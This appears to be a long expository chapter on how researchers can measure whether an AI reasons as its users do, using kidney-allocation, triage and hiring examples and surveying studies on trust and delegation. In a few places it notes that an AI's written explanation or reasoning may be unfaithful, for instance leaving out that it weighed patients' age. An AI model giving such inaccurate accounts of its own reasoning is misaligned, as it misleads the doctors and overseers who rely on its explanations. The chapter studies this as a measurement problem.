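Suppose doctors are asked whether an AI weighed a set of patients as they would have. The geometric means of their predictions are 30% for the share who will say yes and 69% for the share who will say no (geometric means need not add up to 100%). In fact, 40% say yes and 60% say no. Using natural logarithms, the first part of the score is log(0.40 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 0.29 for those who said yes and log(0.60 ÷ 0.69) ≈ −0.14 for those who said no. The first part therefore rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is 0 for a doctor who predicted exactly 40% and 60%, and negative for everyone else.

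This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A doctor who thinks the AI reasons as she does usually expects more colleagues to agree than a sceptical doctor does. So she expects the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, which makes "yes" her best answer. By the same reasoning, a sceptical doctor's best answer is "no".

Prelec's proof assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update those beliefs rationally. It also assumes that two people draw the same conclusion from their own opinions about everyone else exactly when they share an opinion. Under these assumptions, honesty is each person's best strategy if she expects the others to be honest, but a group that agrees in advance to lie can defeat the method.

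*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly with recognition questions. People usually know whether they recognise a name, but a doctor may not know whether an AI reasons as she does, so these results may not carry over. The method also asks every respondent for an extra prediction, and few will understand the formula, so most must trust the researcher's claim that honest answers earn more. A small bonus is also unlikely to persuade someone to answer honestly if she thinks she could lose her job for it.

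### A system that should get a low rating

Users may say that almost any sensible-looking AI reasons as they do. A control can reveal this. The researcher shows some users a system known to reason differently, or keeps the recommendation and replaces its explanation with one from another system. If doctors rate the real explanation 5.6 out of 7 on average and the substitute 5.4, the researcher learns very little from the 5.6. If they rate the substitute 3.1, they can at least tell the two apart.

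A simple scoring formula makes a good control because the researcher knows exactly how it works. Its explanation could list age with a weight of 0.6, for example. The researcher should use only cases in which the formula and the AI choose the same patient, so that doctors can't rate one system higher just because its choice matches theirs. The two explanations should also be similar in length and tone. Past or invented cases are safer than live ones, since nobody should treat a patient on the basis of a substituted explanation. The researcher should tell participants about the substitution afterwards.

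If doctors rate the two explanations similarly, they may have missed the difference or noticed it and thought it unimportant, so the researcher should also ask which factors each system used. The control also can't show whether the AI's own explanation is faithful. If the AI used age but its explanation leaves that out, doctors might correctly prefer that explanation to the substitute and still be wrong about the AI.

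Such controls are not yet standard in measuring reasoning match. Keswani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field needs ways to assess when and how far users feel that an AI reasons as they do. Hegemann and colleagues came close to such a control when they compared careful and risky versions of a car, but those versions differed in behaviour. The experiment with empty explanations for food recommendations changed only the explanation, but it measured trust rather than reasoning match.

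### Asking about particular patients and factors

A question such as "Does this AI reason like you?" leaves the whole comparison to the user. Right after she ranks two patients, a researcher could instead ask her how much waiting time counted in her choice and how much it seemed to count in the AI's. The researcher can then calculate the overlap from her answers.

Several findings favour this approach. People choosing homes reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each factor, but often misidentified their overall method. In the PRISM data, a complaint about the length of particular answers predicted later ratings better than people's general priorities did. Keswani and colleagues cite Corti and colleagues' interviews with physicians, which suggest that users look for a match between the factors they consider and those the AI weighs. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it may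 help to focus on the conscious reasoning people use in specific decisions.

Detailed answers also preserve differences that a single rating hides. Suppose a doctor gives life-years a weight of 0.5, waiting time 0.3 and age 0.2. One AI uses 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and another uses 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both have an overlap of 0.8 with the doctor, so she might rate them equally. But the first differs from her only in how it balances two medical considerations, while the second gives age twice as much weight as she does, which she may find unacceptable.

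The researcher has to choose the right factors to ask about. Keswani and colleagues note that radiologists may care about details of an image while internists care more about test results and the patient's situation. Users can help identify these factors, but Tahaei and colleagues found that 38 of 44 papers reporting public surveys on AI had no participant feedback at the design stage. A long list also tires people and may encourage them to claim that every factor mattered.

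It is better to ask users about real decisions than hypothetical ones. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that hypothetical choices about risk don't predict actual choices, and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. A doctor's account of how she ranked real patients is therefore more useful than her account of how she would rank imaginary ones, provided she still remembers the cases.

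### Sincere answers can still be wrong

These techniques can make users more sincere or their answers more precise, but none can give users knowledge they lack. The Bayesian truth serum, for example, gives a doctor no reason to mention age if she sincerely believes it plays no part in her rankings. Asking her about two particular patients may not help either if she didn't notice that age affected her choice.

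Suppose 30% of doctors let age affect their rankings, but only 10% of all doctors realise they do this. Even if every doctor follows Warner's instructions perfectly, the estimate will be about 10%, because the method counts only the doctors who know they consider age.

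## Checks that do not depend on the user's word

Checking whether an AI reasons as its user does takes evidence about how both of them reason. In the invented kidney example, correcting only the user's weights or only the AI's still gives the wrong overlap. A researcher needs both sets of real weights to find the true overlap of 0.6.

Keswani and colleagues suggest several ways to study how the user reasons, most of them borrowed from cognitive science, and would be more confident in the result the more the methods agree. Some are forms of process tracing, which records what a person looks at, opens or says while deciding, to infer how she decides. The others infer this from her choices. Not all of the methods have a counterpart for the AI.

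| Method | What it records about the user | Counterpart for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information board | Which facts she opens, and in what order | The facts it requests, if it has to request them |
| Eye-tracking | Where her eyes rest, and for how long | None, though researchers can examine its internal activity |
| Thinking aloud | What she says while deciding | Its written reasoning, which may be unfaithful |
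| Changing one fact | Whether her choice changes | The same test |
| Fitting a decision rule | A large number of choices | The same analysis |

### Opening facts one at a time

An information board is a table on a screen with its contents covered. A board comparing two kidney patients on three attributes has six boxes. A doctor clicks on a box to see, for example, the first patient's waiting time, and the box closes when she opens another. The software records which boxes she opens, in what order, how often she goes back to each and how long she keeps it open. Researchers infer that she gives priority to the facts she opens first, revisits or studies longest.

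The order in which she opens the boxes also suggests how she decides. If she opens all three boxes for one patient and then all three for the other, she may be forming an overall impression of each. If she opens both waiting times and then both life-year figures, she is comparing the patients one attribute at a time, as someone counting the points in each patient's favour would. If she usually stops after the life-years, she probably decides on those alone.

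A doctor who never opens the age boxes can't be using the ages in them, unless she guesses a patient's age from something else, such as the expected life-years. Opening the boxes is much weaker evidence that she uses age, because she may look out of habit or curiosity and then ignore what she sees.

The board also changes the task. Every click takes effort, so people may look at fewer facts than they would on an ordinary page and switch to a simpler way of deciding. A doctor who knows the software is recording her clicks may leave the age boxes closed to look fair. The board also can't capture information that doesn't fit into boxes, such as the tone of a referral letter.

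### Following the eyes

Eye-tracking avoids some of these problems because every fact stays visible. A camera records where the doctor's eyes rest, in what order and for how long. She can work more or less as usual, and controlling her gaze for an hour is harder than avoiding a click on a box.

But the time people spend looking at something is not a direct measure of how much it matters to their decision. Keswani and colleagues note that it often reflects how difficult the information is. Suppose the screen gives a patient's waiting time as "1,847 days" and his age as "34". The doctor may look at the waiting time for two seconds and the age for a third of a second, because it takes a moment to work out that 1,847 days is about five years. His age could still decide the case, since a rule such as "children first" takes only a glance to apply and can outweigh everything else on the screen.

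Layout also affects where users look, since readers tend to start at the top left. Researchers can correct for this by changing the order of the attributes between cases, and can make the figures easier to read by giving them in simple units. They still can't tell from a user's gaze which way a fact counted. A doctor who looks at every patient's age may be favouring younger patients or making sure that she doesn't favour them.

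### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, the doctor says whatever passes through her mind as she ranks the patients. The researcher records her and notes each attribute she mentions, each comparison she makes and any rule she seems to follow. The method still relies on her words, but it is less demanding than a questionnaire because she doesn't have to remember, summarise or explain anything. Nisbett and Wilson's participants, by contrast, gave their reasons afterwards.

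Asking people to explain their thinking as they work can change it. In 2011 the psychologists Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. People who simply voiced their thoughts performed about as well as people who worked in silence. Those who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better, which means that asking for explanations altered the thinking it was supposed to record. A researcher should therefore tell the doctor to keep talking as she works, and ask for explanations only after she has finished the case.

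The recording may be incomplete even if thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged. The doctor won't mention an influence she never notices, such as the order of the files, and an experienced specialist may reach some judgments too quickly to put them into words. The doctor can also keep quiet about age as easily as she can leave it off a form. What she says is therefore more useful than what she leaves out. If she remarks on a patient's youth in 14 cases out of 20 and later denies that age crossed her mind, the recording shows that it did. Thinking aloud works well alongside the information board, which is better at ruling a factor out.

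### Changing one fact at a time

None of these methods shows directly that a fact affected the decision. Researchers can test this by changing the fact and seeing whether the decision changes. Keswani and colleagues propose doing this with the features that users say are important. If the doctor says waiting time matters a great deal but her choices stay the same whatever the patients' waiting times, she is overstating its importance. The test is just as useful for features she says she ignores.

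Suppose the doctor, who believes that age plays no part in her rankings, sees 20 pairs of patients. The patients in each pair have the same expected life-years and waiting time and differ only in age. If age played no part, she would pick the younger patient about half the time. Instead she picks the younger one in 17 of the 20 pairs. Coin tosses would pick the younger patient in 17 or more pairs only about 0.1% of the time, so age does affect her rankings, even though she believes it doesn't.

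The researcher then gives the AI the same 20 pairs, and it picks the younger patient in all of them. This exposes the omission in its explanation, but it also makes the doctor and the AI look misleadingly alike. When two patients differ only in age, even a tiny weight on age decides between them, so the doctor's weight of 0.2 and the AI's weight of 0.6 produce nearly the same answers.

To measure how much age counts, the researcher has to weigh it against another factor. Suppose the older patient in each pair now scores 0.2 higher for life-years, the waiting times are still equal, and the age score falls evenly from 1 at age 20 to 0 at age 80. The older patient's advantage in life-years is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the doctor and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the AI. Each year of age difference favors the younger patient by 0.2 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.0033 for the doctor and 0.6 ÷ 60 = 0.01 for the AI. The doctor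 therefore switches to the younger patient when the age gap passes 30 years, and the AI does so when the gap passes 4 years.

| Age gap | Doctor picks | AI picks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Older patient | Older patient |
| 12 years | Older patient | Younger patient |
| 24 years | Older patient | Younger patient |
| 36 years | Younger patient | Younger patient |

The switching points give the relative weights. For the doctor, a gap of 30 years is 0.5 on the age score, so age counts 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times as much as life-years. For the AI, a gap of 4 years is about 0.067, so age counts 0.2 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 3 times as much. A similar series of pairs for waiting time would give the remaining weight. If both the doctor and the AI do add up weighted scores, the researcher could then calculate the true overlap of 0.6 without asking either to describe anything.

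Twenty pairs of patients who differ only in age make the test's purpose obvious, and a doctor who wants to look fair will alternate between the younger and the older. It is safer to hide the pairs among ordinary cases, or to show her the same case twice, some days apart, with one patient's age changed. Some pairs will also look odd, because doctors rarely see a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same expected life-years. A doctor who doubts the figures may pick the younger patient because she thinks he will live longer, in which case she is using age only as a clue to life expectancy.

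An AI is easier to test than a person in some respects. Researchers can give it thousands of pairs of cases and start afresh each time, so it can't match its answers to earlier ones. But a system that reads whole medical records may infer age from other details, such as a mention of grandchildren or a pension. If researchers change only the stated age, those details still indicate the original one, and the AI's choice may stay the same even though its choices depend heavily on age. A language model's choice may also depend on wording, so researchers should test each pair in several wordings.

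### Fitting a rule to many choices

With enough varied choices, researchers can estimate all the weights together. They pick a family of possible rules, find the rule that best predicts the person's choices, and test it on choices they held back. Morris and colleagues used this method to check people's reports about homes and films, and found the reports mostly accurate. The method also applies to an AI. If the researcher gives the doctor and the AI the same cases and fits the same family of rules to both, she can compare the fitted rules directly.

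The answer depends on the family she picks, and not everyone adds up weighted scores. Cousins and colleagues built a family from the kinds of rules that people describe in interviews and that psychologists have documented.

Their models decide in two stages. The first edits the attributes one at a time. It may ignore an attribute, reduce it to a threshold (so that a patient's dependants count as "none" or "any") or give each extra unit less value than the one before. How it edits one attribute can also depend on another, so that waiting time might count differently for patients with little to gain. The second stage combines the edited attributes, for example by counting how many favour each patient or by using only the most prominent attribute on which the two patients differ.

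Another way to combine the attributes is the Bradley–Terry rule, which gives each patient a score and turns any two patients' scores into a probability of choosing one over the other. Under this rule the odds multiply, so if the doctor prefers patient A to patient B with odds of 4 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, she will prefer A to C with odds of 8 to 1. She picks A about 89% of the time, and her occasional choice of C counts as ordinary variation.

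Cousins and colleagues derive the family of models from a few assumptions about choice, which they offer partly as descriptions of people and partly as ideals. One is that the order in which two patients appear doesn't affect the choice between them. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right violated this assumption. So would a doctor who tends to favour whichever patient she reads about last, and no model in the family could represent her.

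The models' accuracy at predicting kidney choices is only weak evidence that people use these particular rules, because models that work quite differently did about as well. The approach is more clearly useful for understanding the AI. Anyone can read the rules an AI built this way decides by, without having to infer them from its behaviour or trust its explanation, so only the user's reasoning remains uncertain.

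### Different rules, same decisions

Choices alone can't show how someone decides, because different rules can lead to the same decisions. Suppose a doctor and an AI learn only whether each patient has a large expected benefit, has waited a long time and is under 50. The AI gives these facts weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and adds them up. The doctor picks the patient who is ahead on more of the three, without weighting them.

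When two patients differ on all three facts, one of them is ahead on at least two. Any two of the AI's weights add up to more than the third, since even the two smallest total 0.60 and the largest is 0.40. The doctor and the AI will therefore agree on every such pair, so testing more of these pairs would reveal no difference between them.

Exact figures can distinguish the AI's rule from the doctor's. Suppose patient A is ahead by 0.9 on life-years, while patient B is ahead by 0.1 on both waiting time and age. The AI gives A an advantage of 0.36 and B an advantage of 0.06, so it picks A. The doctor picks B, who is ahead on two of the three factors. Researchers learn most from cases like this one, where the rules they are considering give different answers.

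There will always be rules that nobody has thought of. Cousins and colleagues note that a neural network could learn to imitate a person's threshold almost perfectly while computing its answers in a way nobody can follow. Better test cases can't exclude every such possibility, but process tracing can make some of them unlikely. A doctor who opens an information board one attribute at a time, and barely pauses over the size of each difference, is probably counting. Equivalent evidence about the AI has to come from inside the system.

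### Comparing mistakes

When questions have right answers, mistakes reveal more about how people reason than correct answers do. Everyone who gets a question right gives the same answer, however they reached it. But if two students give the same strange wrong answer, a teacher will suspect that they misunderstood the same thing.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, apply this idea to people and machines that identify objects in pictures. They start from an existing measure, error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. It asks how often two systems are right or wrong on the same pictures, compared with what chance would produce:

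error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

Suppose a person and an AI each identify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would be expected to both be right on 64 pictures and both be wrong on 4, an overlap of 0.68. Suppose they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, an overlap of 0.84. Their error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect overlap.

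This measure doesn't account for which wrong answer was given, so an AI that mistakes a bear for a cat gets the same score as one that mistakes it for a book. Xu and colleagues therefore propose misclassification agreement, which uses only the pictures that the person and the AI both got wrong and applies the same formula to how often they gave the same wrong answer. If their answers match on 9 of 12 such pictures, and 3 matches would be expected by chance, the score is (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67.

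Their other new measure, class-level error similarity, compares how the two systems' mistakes on each type of object are distributed among the wrong answers. It doesn't require comparing answers picture by picture, so researchers can use it with old experiments on people for which only the totals survive.

Xu and colleagues compared people with image-recognition models on 14 sets of artificially distorted pictures. Pairs of machines were the most alike, pairs of people generally came next, and pairs of a person and a machine were the least alike. Within a given set of pictures, they also found a strong link between making similar mistakes and having similar internal processing. They had no recordings of brain activity, so they could test this link only between machines, and it is unknown whether it also holds between a person and a machine.

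The pictures used can affect the scores. On some badly distorted sets, two systems had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, probably because both failed on the same impossible pictures and then guessed differently. At the other extreme, systems that are nearly always right make too few mistakes to compare. The method also needs an agreed right answer. It could help show whether an AI reads scans as a radiologist does, but it can't be used for decisions about who should get a kidney, because they have no agreed right answer.

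### Measured matches in battlefield triage

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment that develops AI for battlefield triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first and there is also often no right answer. According to Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme aims to score how closely an AI matches a trusted human on a few attributes, and to use the score as a basis for trust, meaning willingness to delegate.

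The attributes describe a decision-maker's priorities, such as how much a medic favours casualties from his own unit, or how much weight he gives to whether a casualty was to blame for the incident. Researchers infer them from decisions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) created 62 triage scenarios, each designed to test one attribute. A poster from Kitware (2025), a contractor on the programme, calculates alignment from the gap between the AI's average value on an attribute and the target value. But an AI that gives some preference to its own side in every scenario can have the same average as one that gives complete preference in half of them and none in the rest.

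*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how such a score relates to trust. The researchers studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant first made decisions in an assessment of the attributes. Participants then saw decisions by AI systems that matched their results closely, systems that matched them poorly and an ordinary version, and rated their trust in each. The researchers calculated alignment by comparing each participant's decisions with the AI's.

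Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The score predicted delegation better. When participants who delegated had to pick between the aligned system and the ordinary one, they chose the aligned system 85% of the time. McVay and colleagues also found that the assessment predicted people's behavior in a more realistic virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties. This suggests that the assessment measured real priorities and not just a way of answering test questions.

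Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, report two experiments from the same line of research. In the first, participants put more trust in decision-makers whose attributes were closer to their own, and this held for six attributes. The second used more realistic medical scenarios and included AI systems, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use them. Keswani and colleagues sum up this research by saying that people trust AIs they perceive as deciding as they would. That differs from what the experiments found, since a participant may trust a well-matched system because she likes its decisions, without judging whether it thinks as she does.

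A pilot study came close to measuring both kinds of match. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave 263 civilians without medical training a series of triage decisions, then showed them how a simulated decision-maker had handled a similar case. The alignment score was 1 if the participant and the decision-maker had made the same choice and 0 if they had made opposite ones. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high with a score of 1 as with a score of 0.

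The trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach was like the participant's own. Smith and colleagues therefore asked about perceived alignment, but they counted the answers as part of trust and did not compare them with the score. Counting the answers as trust also makes the main result harder to interpret, because someone who has just seen a decision-maker choose as she did will naturally agree that its approach is like hers, and this raises her trust rating even if she would not rely on it for anything.

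Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw explanations. They suggest that explanations helped most when the participant and the decision-maker had made the same choice, but they found no statistically significant differences between the groups with and without explanations, and no significant interaction with alignment.

The British military has since run trials with a similar design. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes how researchers set AI systems either to match or to depart from a participant's assessed preferences, then asked whether the participant would delegate to those systems. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions had come from an AI. This precaution is useful because it keeps people's general feelings about AI out of their answers.

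### Matching decisions and matching reasons

The triage studies base their scores on decisions, so they can't distinguish a system that shares a medic's reasons from one that only chooses the same casualties. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied reasons and recommendations independently. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for a different reason, and the third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option.

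When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. They picked the advisor that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues think people may want advice that shows them an alternative in terms they care about. The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks. Here they could also refuse all three, and they did so in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

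Given the refusals, the military figure of 85% is weak evidence of whether people would hand over a decision they could keep. It shows which system they prefer when they have to choose one. Park and colleagues also did not measure cognitive alignment. They inferred each person's values from a questionnaire, which is another self-report, and the advisors' reasons were arguments written to fit a value, not a record of how any system had reached its recommendation.

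McVay and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all relate a calculated match to trust or to people's choice of AI, but none of them tests whether users can tell how good the match is. Testing this would require a rating and a measurement from the same people. Researchers could fit a rule to each doctor's choices, then show her several simple formulas whose weights overlap with those of her rule by, for example, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a faithful explanation. If she saw only cases on which every formula chose the same patient as she did, she could not use the decisions to judge the overlap. Ratings that still rose with the overlap would show that doctors can recognise reasoning like their own. If the ratings rose only when the formulas could disagree with her, she would be rating how often their decisions matched hers.

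## What to do when the report and the behaviour disagree

A doctor may rate an AI's reasoning as very close to her own even though the rules fitted to her choices and to the AI's have little in common. Her rating still counts as evidence, because a fitted rule can also be wrong, and on some questions a user's word is better evidence than her behaviour.

### What self-reports have outperformed

Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, make a strong case for asking people directly. Implicit measures infer thoughts and feelings from how people perform on a task, usually from their speed or errors. In the best-known one, the implicit association test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can with two keys. Someone who is slower when old faces share a key with pleasant words gets a score that suggests a bias against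 old people. Psychologists adopted such tests partly because they hoped that people's wish to look good would not affect the results.

Testing people in public can change their scores on implicit tests as well as on questionnaires. *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?*, a set of Italian lecture slides on the paper, quotes a study in which public testing lowered apparent anti-gay prejudice by 0.40 standard deviations on an implicit test, and by 0.17 and 0.35 on two questionnaires. The slides also give the paper's main figures.

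| | Self-reports | Implicit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two sittings | about 0.75 | about 0.50 |
| Correlation with behaviour | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.11 to 0.36 |

The second row probably overstates how well self-reports predict behaviour, because researchers often rely on self-reports to measure behaviour such as condom use. Still, Krosnick, Stark and Scott (2024), in *Increasing the Validity of Implicit Measures*, also conclude that implicit measures predict little that self-reports don't.

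Researchers disagree about whether implicit measures detect anything unconscious. Corneille and Gawronski doubt it, since people can predict their own scores fairly well. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) found that such predictions failed, or worked only for people whose implicit and stated attitudes agreed. They suggest that people infer their scores from attitudes they know they have.

None of this shows that self-reports outperform choices or process tracing. In *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (2025), Corneille and Gawronski say that their argument covers implicit measures, but not every performance task or every use of response times. Keswani and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for the broader claim that people's accounts of their reasoning are more accurate than many other forms of elicitation, but its comparison doesn't support that.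 The comparison also mostly concerned attitudes, and someone can know what she thinks of old people without knowing how she ranks patients.

Research on choices offers less support for self-report, but the support is more relevant. Morris and colleagues judged people's reports by their choices, so the results, though mostly favourable, can't show that reports are better than choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which a plain question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable picture of people's general attitude to risk. The answers also predicted behaviour in experiments with real money, which hypothetical gambles often fail to do. A direct question can therefore be more useful than an artificial choice, at least for measuring a general tendency.

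### When the impression is what matters

A hospital that wants to know whether doctors will use a system has good reason to ask how similar its reasoning seems to them, because people act on what they believe about an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were more likely to hand over a decision the more strongly they believed that the AI would get it right. If a doctor finds a system's reasoning alien, she may not rely on it even if the measured overlap is 0.95. On this view, the hospital needs to measure perceived alignment, and a doctor can't be wrong about how similar the reasoning seems to her.

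The argument works for predicting use, but it doesn't show that the use is wise. Keswani and colleagues want systems on which users are "both willing and justified to rely". A doctor who delegates because of a misleading explanation is willing to rely on the system but not justified in doing so.

Such mistakes seem common. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans made nine economic choices, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, participants gave a stranger 27 of 100 tokens and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In one gamble, they staked 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but it staked 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's.

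Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Generous people expected a more generous AI, even in a sharing problem they had not faced themselves, and experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce the effect. People with different tastes can't all be right that one AI shares them, even if models newer than GPT-4o choose more as people expect. The experiment concerned matching choices, so it is an inference that people also project their own reasoning onto an AI.

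He and colleagues use a simple model to show how projection can harm users. In the model, the AI does what suits the average person, and a user's ideal choice differs from that by θ. If she delegates the choice, she loses θ². If she imagines that the AI will move a fraction ρ of the way towards her taste, she expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ².

Suppose θ is 1.2, ρ is 0.4, and the user would lose 0.8 in effort by working out the right choice herself. She expects to lose only 0.6² × 1.2² ≈ 0.52 by delegating, so she delegates, but she actually loses 1.44, more than she would have lost without the AI. A user with more unusual tastes, with θ at 2, expects to lose 1.44 by delegating, so she does the work herself and loses only 0.8.

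Even a real match may not be enough to make people delegate. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues split almost evenly when choosing an advisor to act for them between one that shared their values, one that shared their decision and one that shared both. People with the strongest values were also the most likely to refuse help with drafting a message. The top third of participants refused in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the bottom third. The study did not measure how similar to themselves participants found the advisors, but the results suggest that a hospital should ask doctors directly whether they would delegate.

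### Reasoning the user would stand by

Endorsed reasoning is the reasoning a person would stand by on reflection, which may differ from the reasoning they use. Only self-report can measure it. For example, a doctor has to say whether she approves of considering age, because no record of her choices or eye movements can show this.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which best explain what a person does, and from deep preferences, which would best serve her underlying values. A user who thinks an AI could do better than her may want it to "do as I say, not as I do". They consider deep preferences ideal in some ways but the hardest to elicit.

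An AI's score depends on whether the target is how a person decides or how she thinks she should decide. The invented doctor gives life-years, waiting time and age weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that on reflection she endorses 0.6, 0.4 and 0. An AI that copies her actual weights has an overlap of 1.0 with the first target but only 0.8 with the second. An AI that uses the endorsed weights has the reverse scores. A researcher who reports a single figure should say which target it refers to.

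The user's authority over what she endorses is limited, because she can lie about it or approve of a rule in words but reject its results. For example, a doctor who says age should count for nothing may change her mind when her rule gives a kidney to a man of 80 instead of a woman of 20 because he has waited a week longer. Her endorsement means more once she has seen cases in which the rule changes the decision. Even then, a developer learns from it only how the AI should reason, so someone still has to check whether the AI reasons that way.

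### The hiring manager

A hiring manager might praise varied backgrounds but pick graduates of elite universities. When what people say conflicts with what they choose, machine-learning researchers have usually relied on the choices. Keswani and colleagues, however, argue that people will trust an AI that reasons as they do only if it follows reasoning they endorse.

The first step is to check that the report and the behaviour conflict. Variety is a feature of a whole team. If a team already has four graduates of one university, the manager might choose the fifth person from somewhere else, and a model that scores applicants one at a time can't represent that. Elite graduates may also have had better test results, which could explain why she chose them. A researcher can rule out both explanations by giving her 40 pairs of equally good applications that differ only in the university, for a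 team with no members yet. If she picks the elite graduate in 30 of the pairs, her choices do conflict with what she says, and there are at least four ways to interpret the conflict.

| Reading | Evidence for it | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know | She guesses far too low when paid to say how often she chose elite graduates | Show her the pattern before adopting either rule |
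| She is hiding it | She gives a different account when her employer can't see it | Treat neither rule as endorsed, and follow the employer's policy and the law |
| She wants to look good | Her mistakes about herself nearly all flatter her | Use the trade-offs she accepts in particular cases |
| She falls short of an ideal | She regrets the pattern and chooses to hide university names | Follow the ideal |

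The paid guess is a useful place to start. If the manager guesses 21 out of 40, she probably doesn't know about the pattern. If she guesses 29, she knows, and is either hiding it or failing to live up to an ideal. A low guess is less conclusive, because she may give up a small bonus to hide what she knows.

Morris and colleagues found that people are often accurate about attributes that have a label, and every application names a university, so we shouldn't assume by default that the reviewer doesn't know what sways her. Ignorance is more plausible if she is responding to a confident writing style that elite graduates happen to share.

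A manager may underestimate how much a candidate's university affects her hiring choices because she doesn't know, or because she wants to look good and has deceived herself. To help tell these apart, the researcher can ask about several attributes. Honest mistakes should sometimes make her look better and sometimes worse. If she underestimates the effect of university, good looks and shared hobbies, and overestimates the effect of experience, the errors probably come from a wish to look good. The researcher can also ask how much experience she would give up for a more varied team. This is more informative than asking whether she values variety, since almost everyone will say yes to that.

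If a user says that she ignores where candidates studied but she still favours elite graduates, offering to hide the university names can help show whether her report describes an ideal or conceals a preference. She has a reason to accept if she wants to stop favouring them, and a reason to refuse, at least in private, if she is content to continue. If she favours them mainly at the end of a long day, she may be relying on a shortcut that she would reject when fresh.

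Acting on the wrong reading can cause problems. If the manager's report describes how she wants to decide, an AI that copies her actual choices will preserve the habit she wants to break. If she is hiding her real preference and the AI follows her stated one, she may quietly overrule the AI, and a record of her overrides would then be further evidence of what she really prefers. More than one reading can be true of the same person.

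### Showing her the conflict

Keswani and colleagues suggest presenting such conflicts to users through charts and text in a safe, anonymous setting. The manager would say why she thinks the conflict exists and whether to update the model or her decisions. She could also flag reasoning she wants the AI to avoid. They hope giving her control will keep her from becoming defensive, but acknowledge there is little evidence on how to do this well. Full anonymity is also difficult, because the system must identify whose model to update. It could at least keep the exchange from her employer.

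Economists have run the closest experiments. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had picked, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 students inconsistencies in their hypothetical retirement investments. After reconsidering, the students made choices that were more consistent with almost all of the rules.

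*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which participants often kept choices that broke a rule and considered them reasonable in context. It also reports a criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may exaggerate how much the rules appeal to people. Telling someone that her choices are inconsistent hints that she ought to fix them. The manager therefore needs equally easy ways to change her choices, change her stated rule or leave both alone. Her case is also more delicate than a choice between lotteries, because one answer sounds much better than the other.

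Asking a user why her report and her behaviour disagree may also prompt her to invent a reason, as people did in the choice-blindness experiment. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick, handing participants the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and then had them choose between the same faces again. Participants became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected. Believing that one made a choice, and perhaps explaining it, can apparently create a preference.

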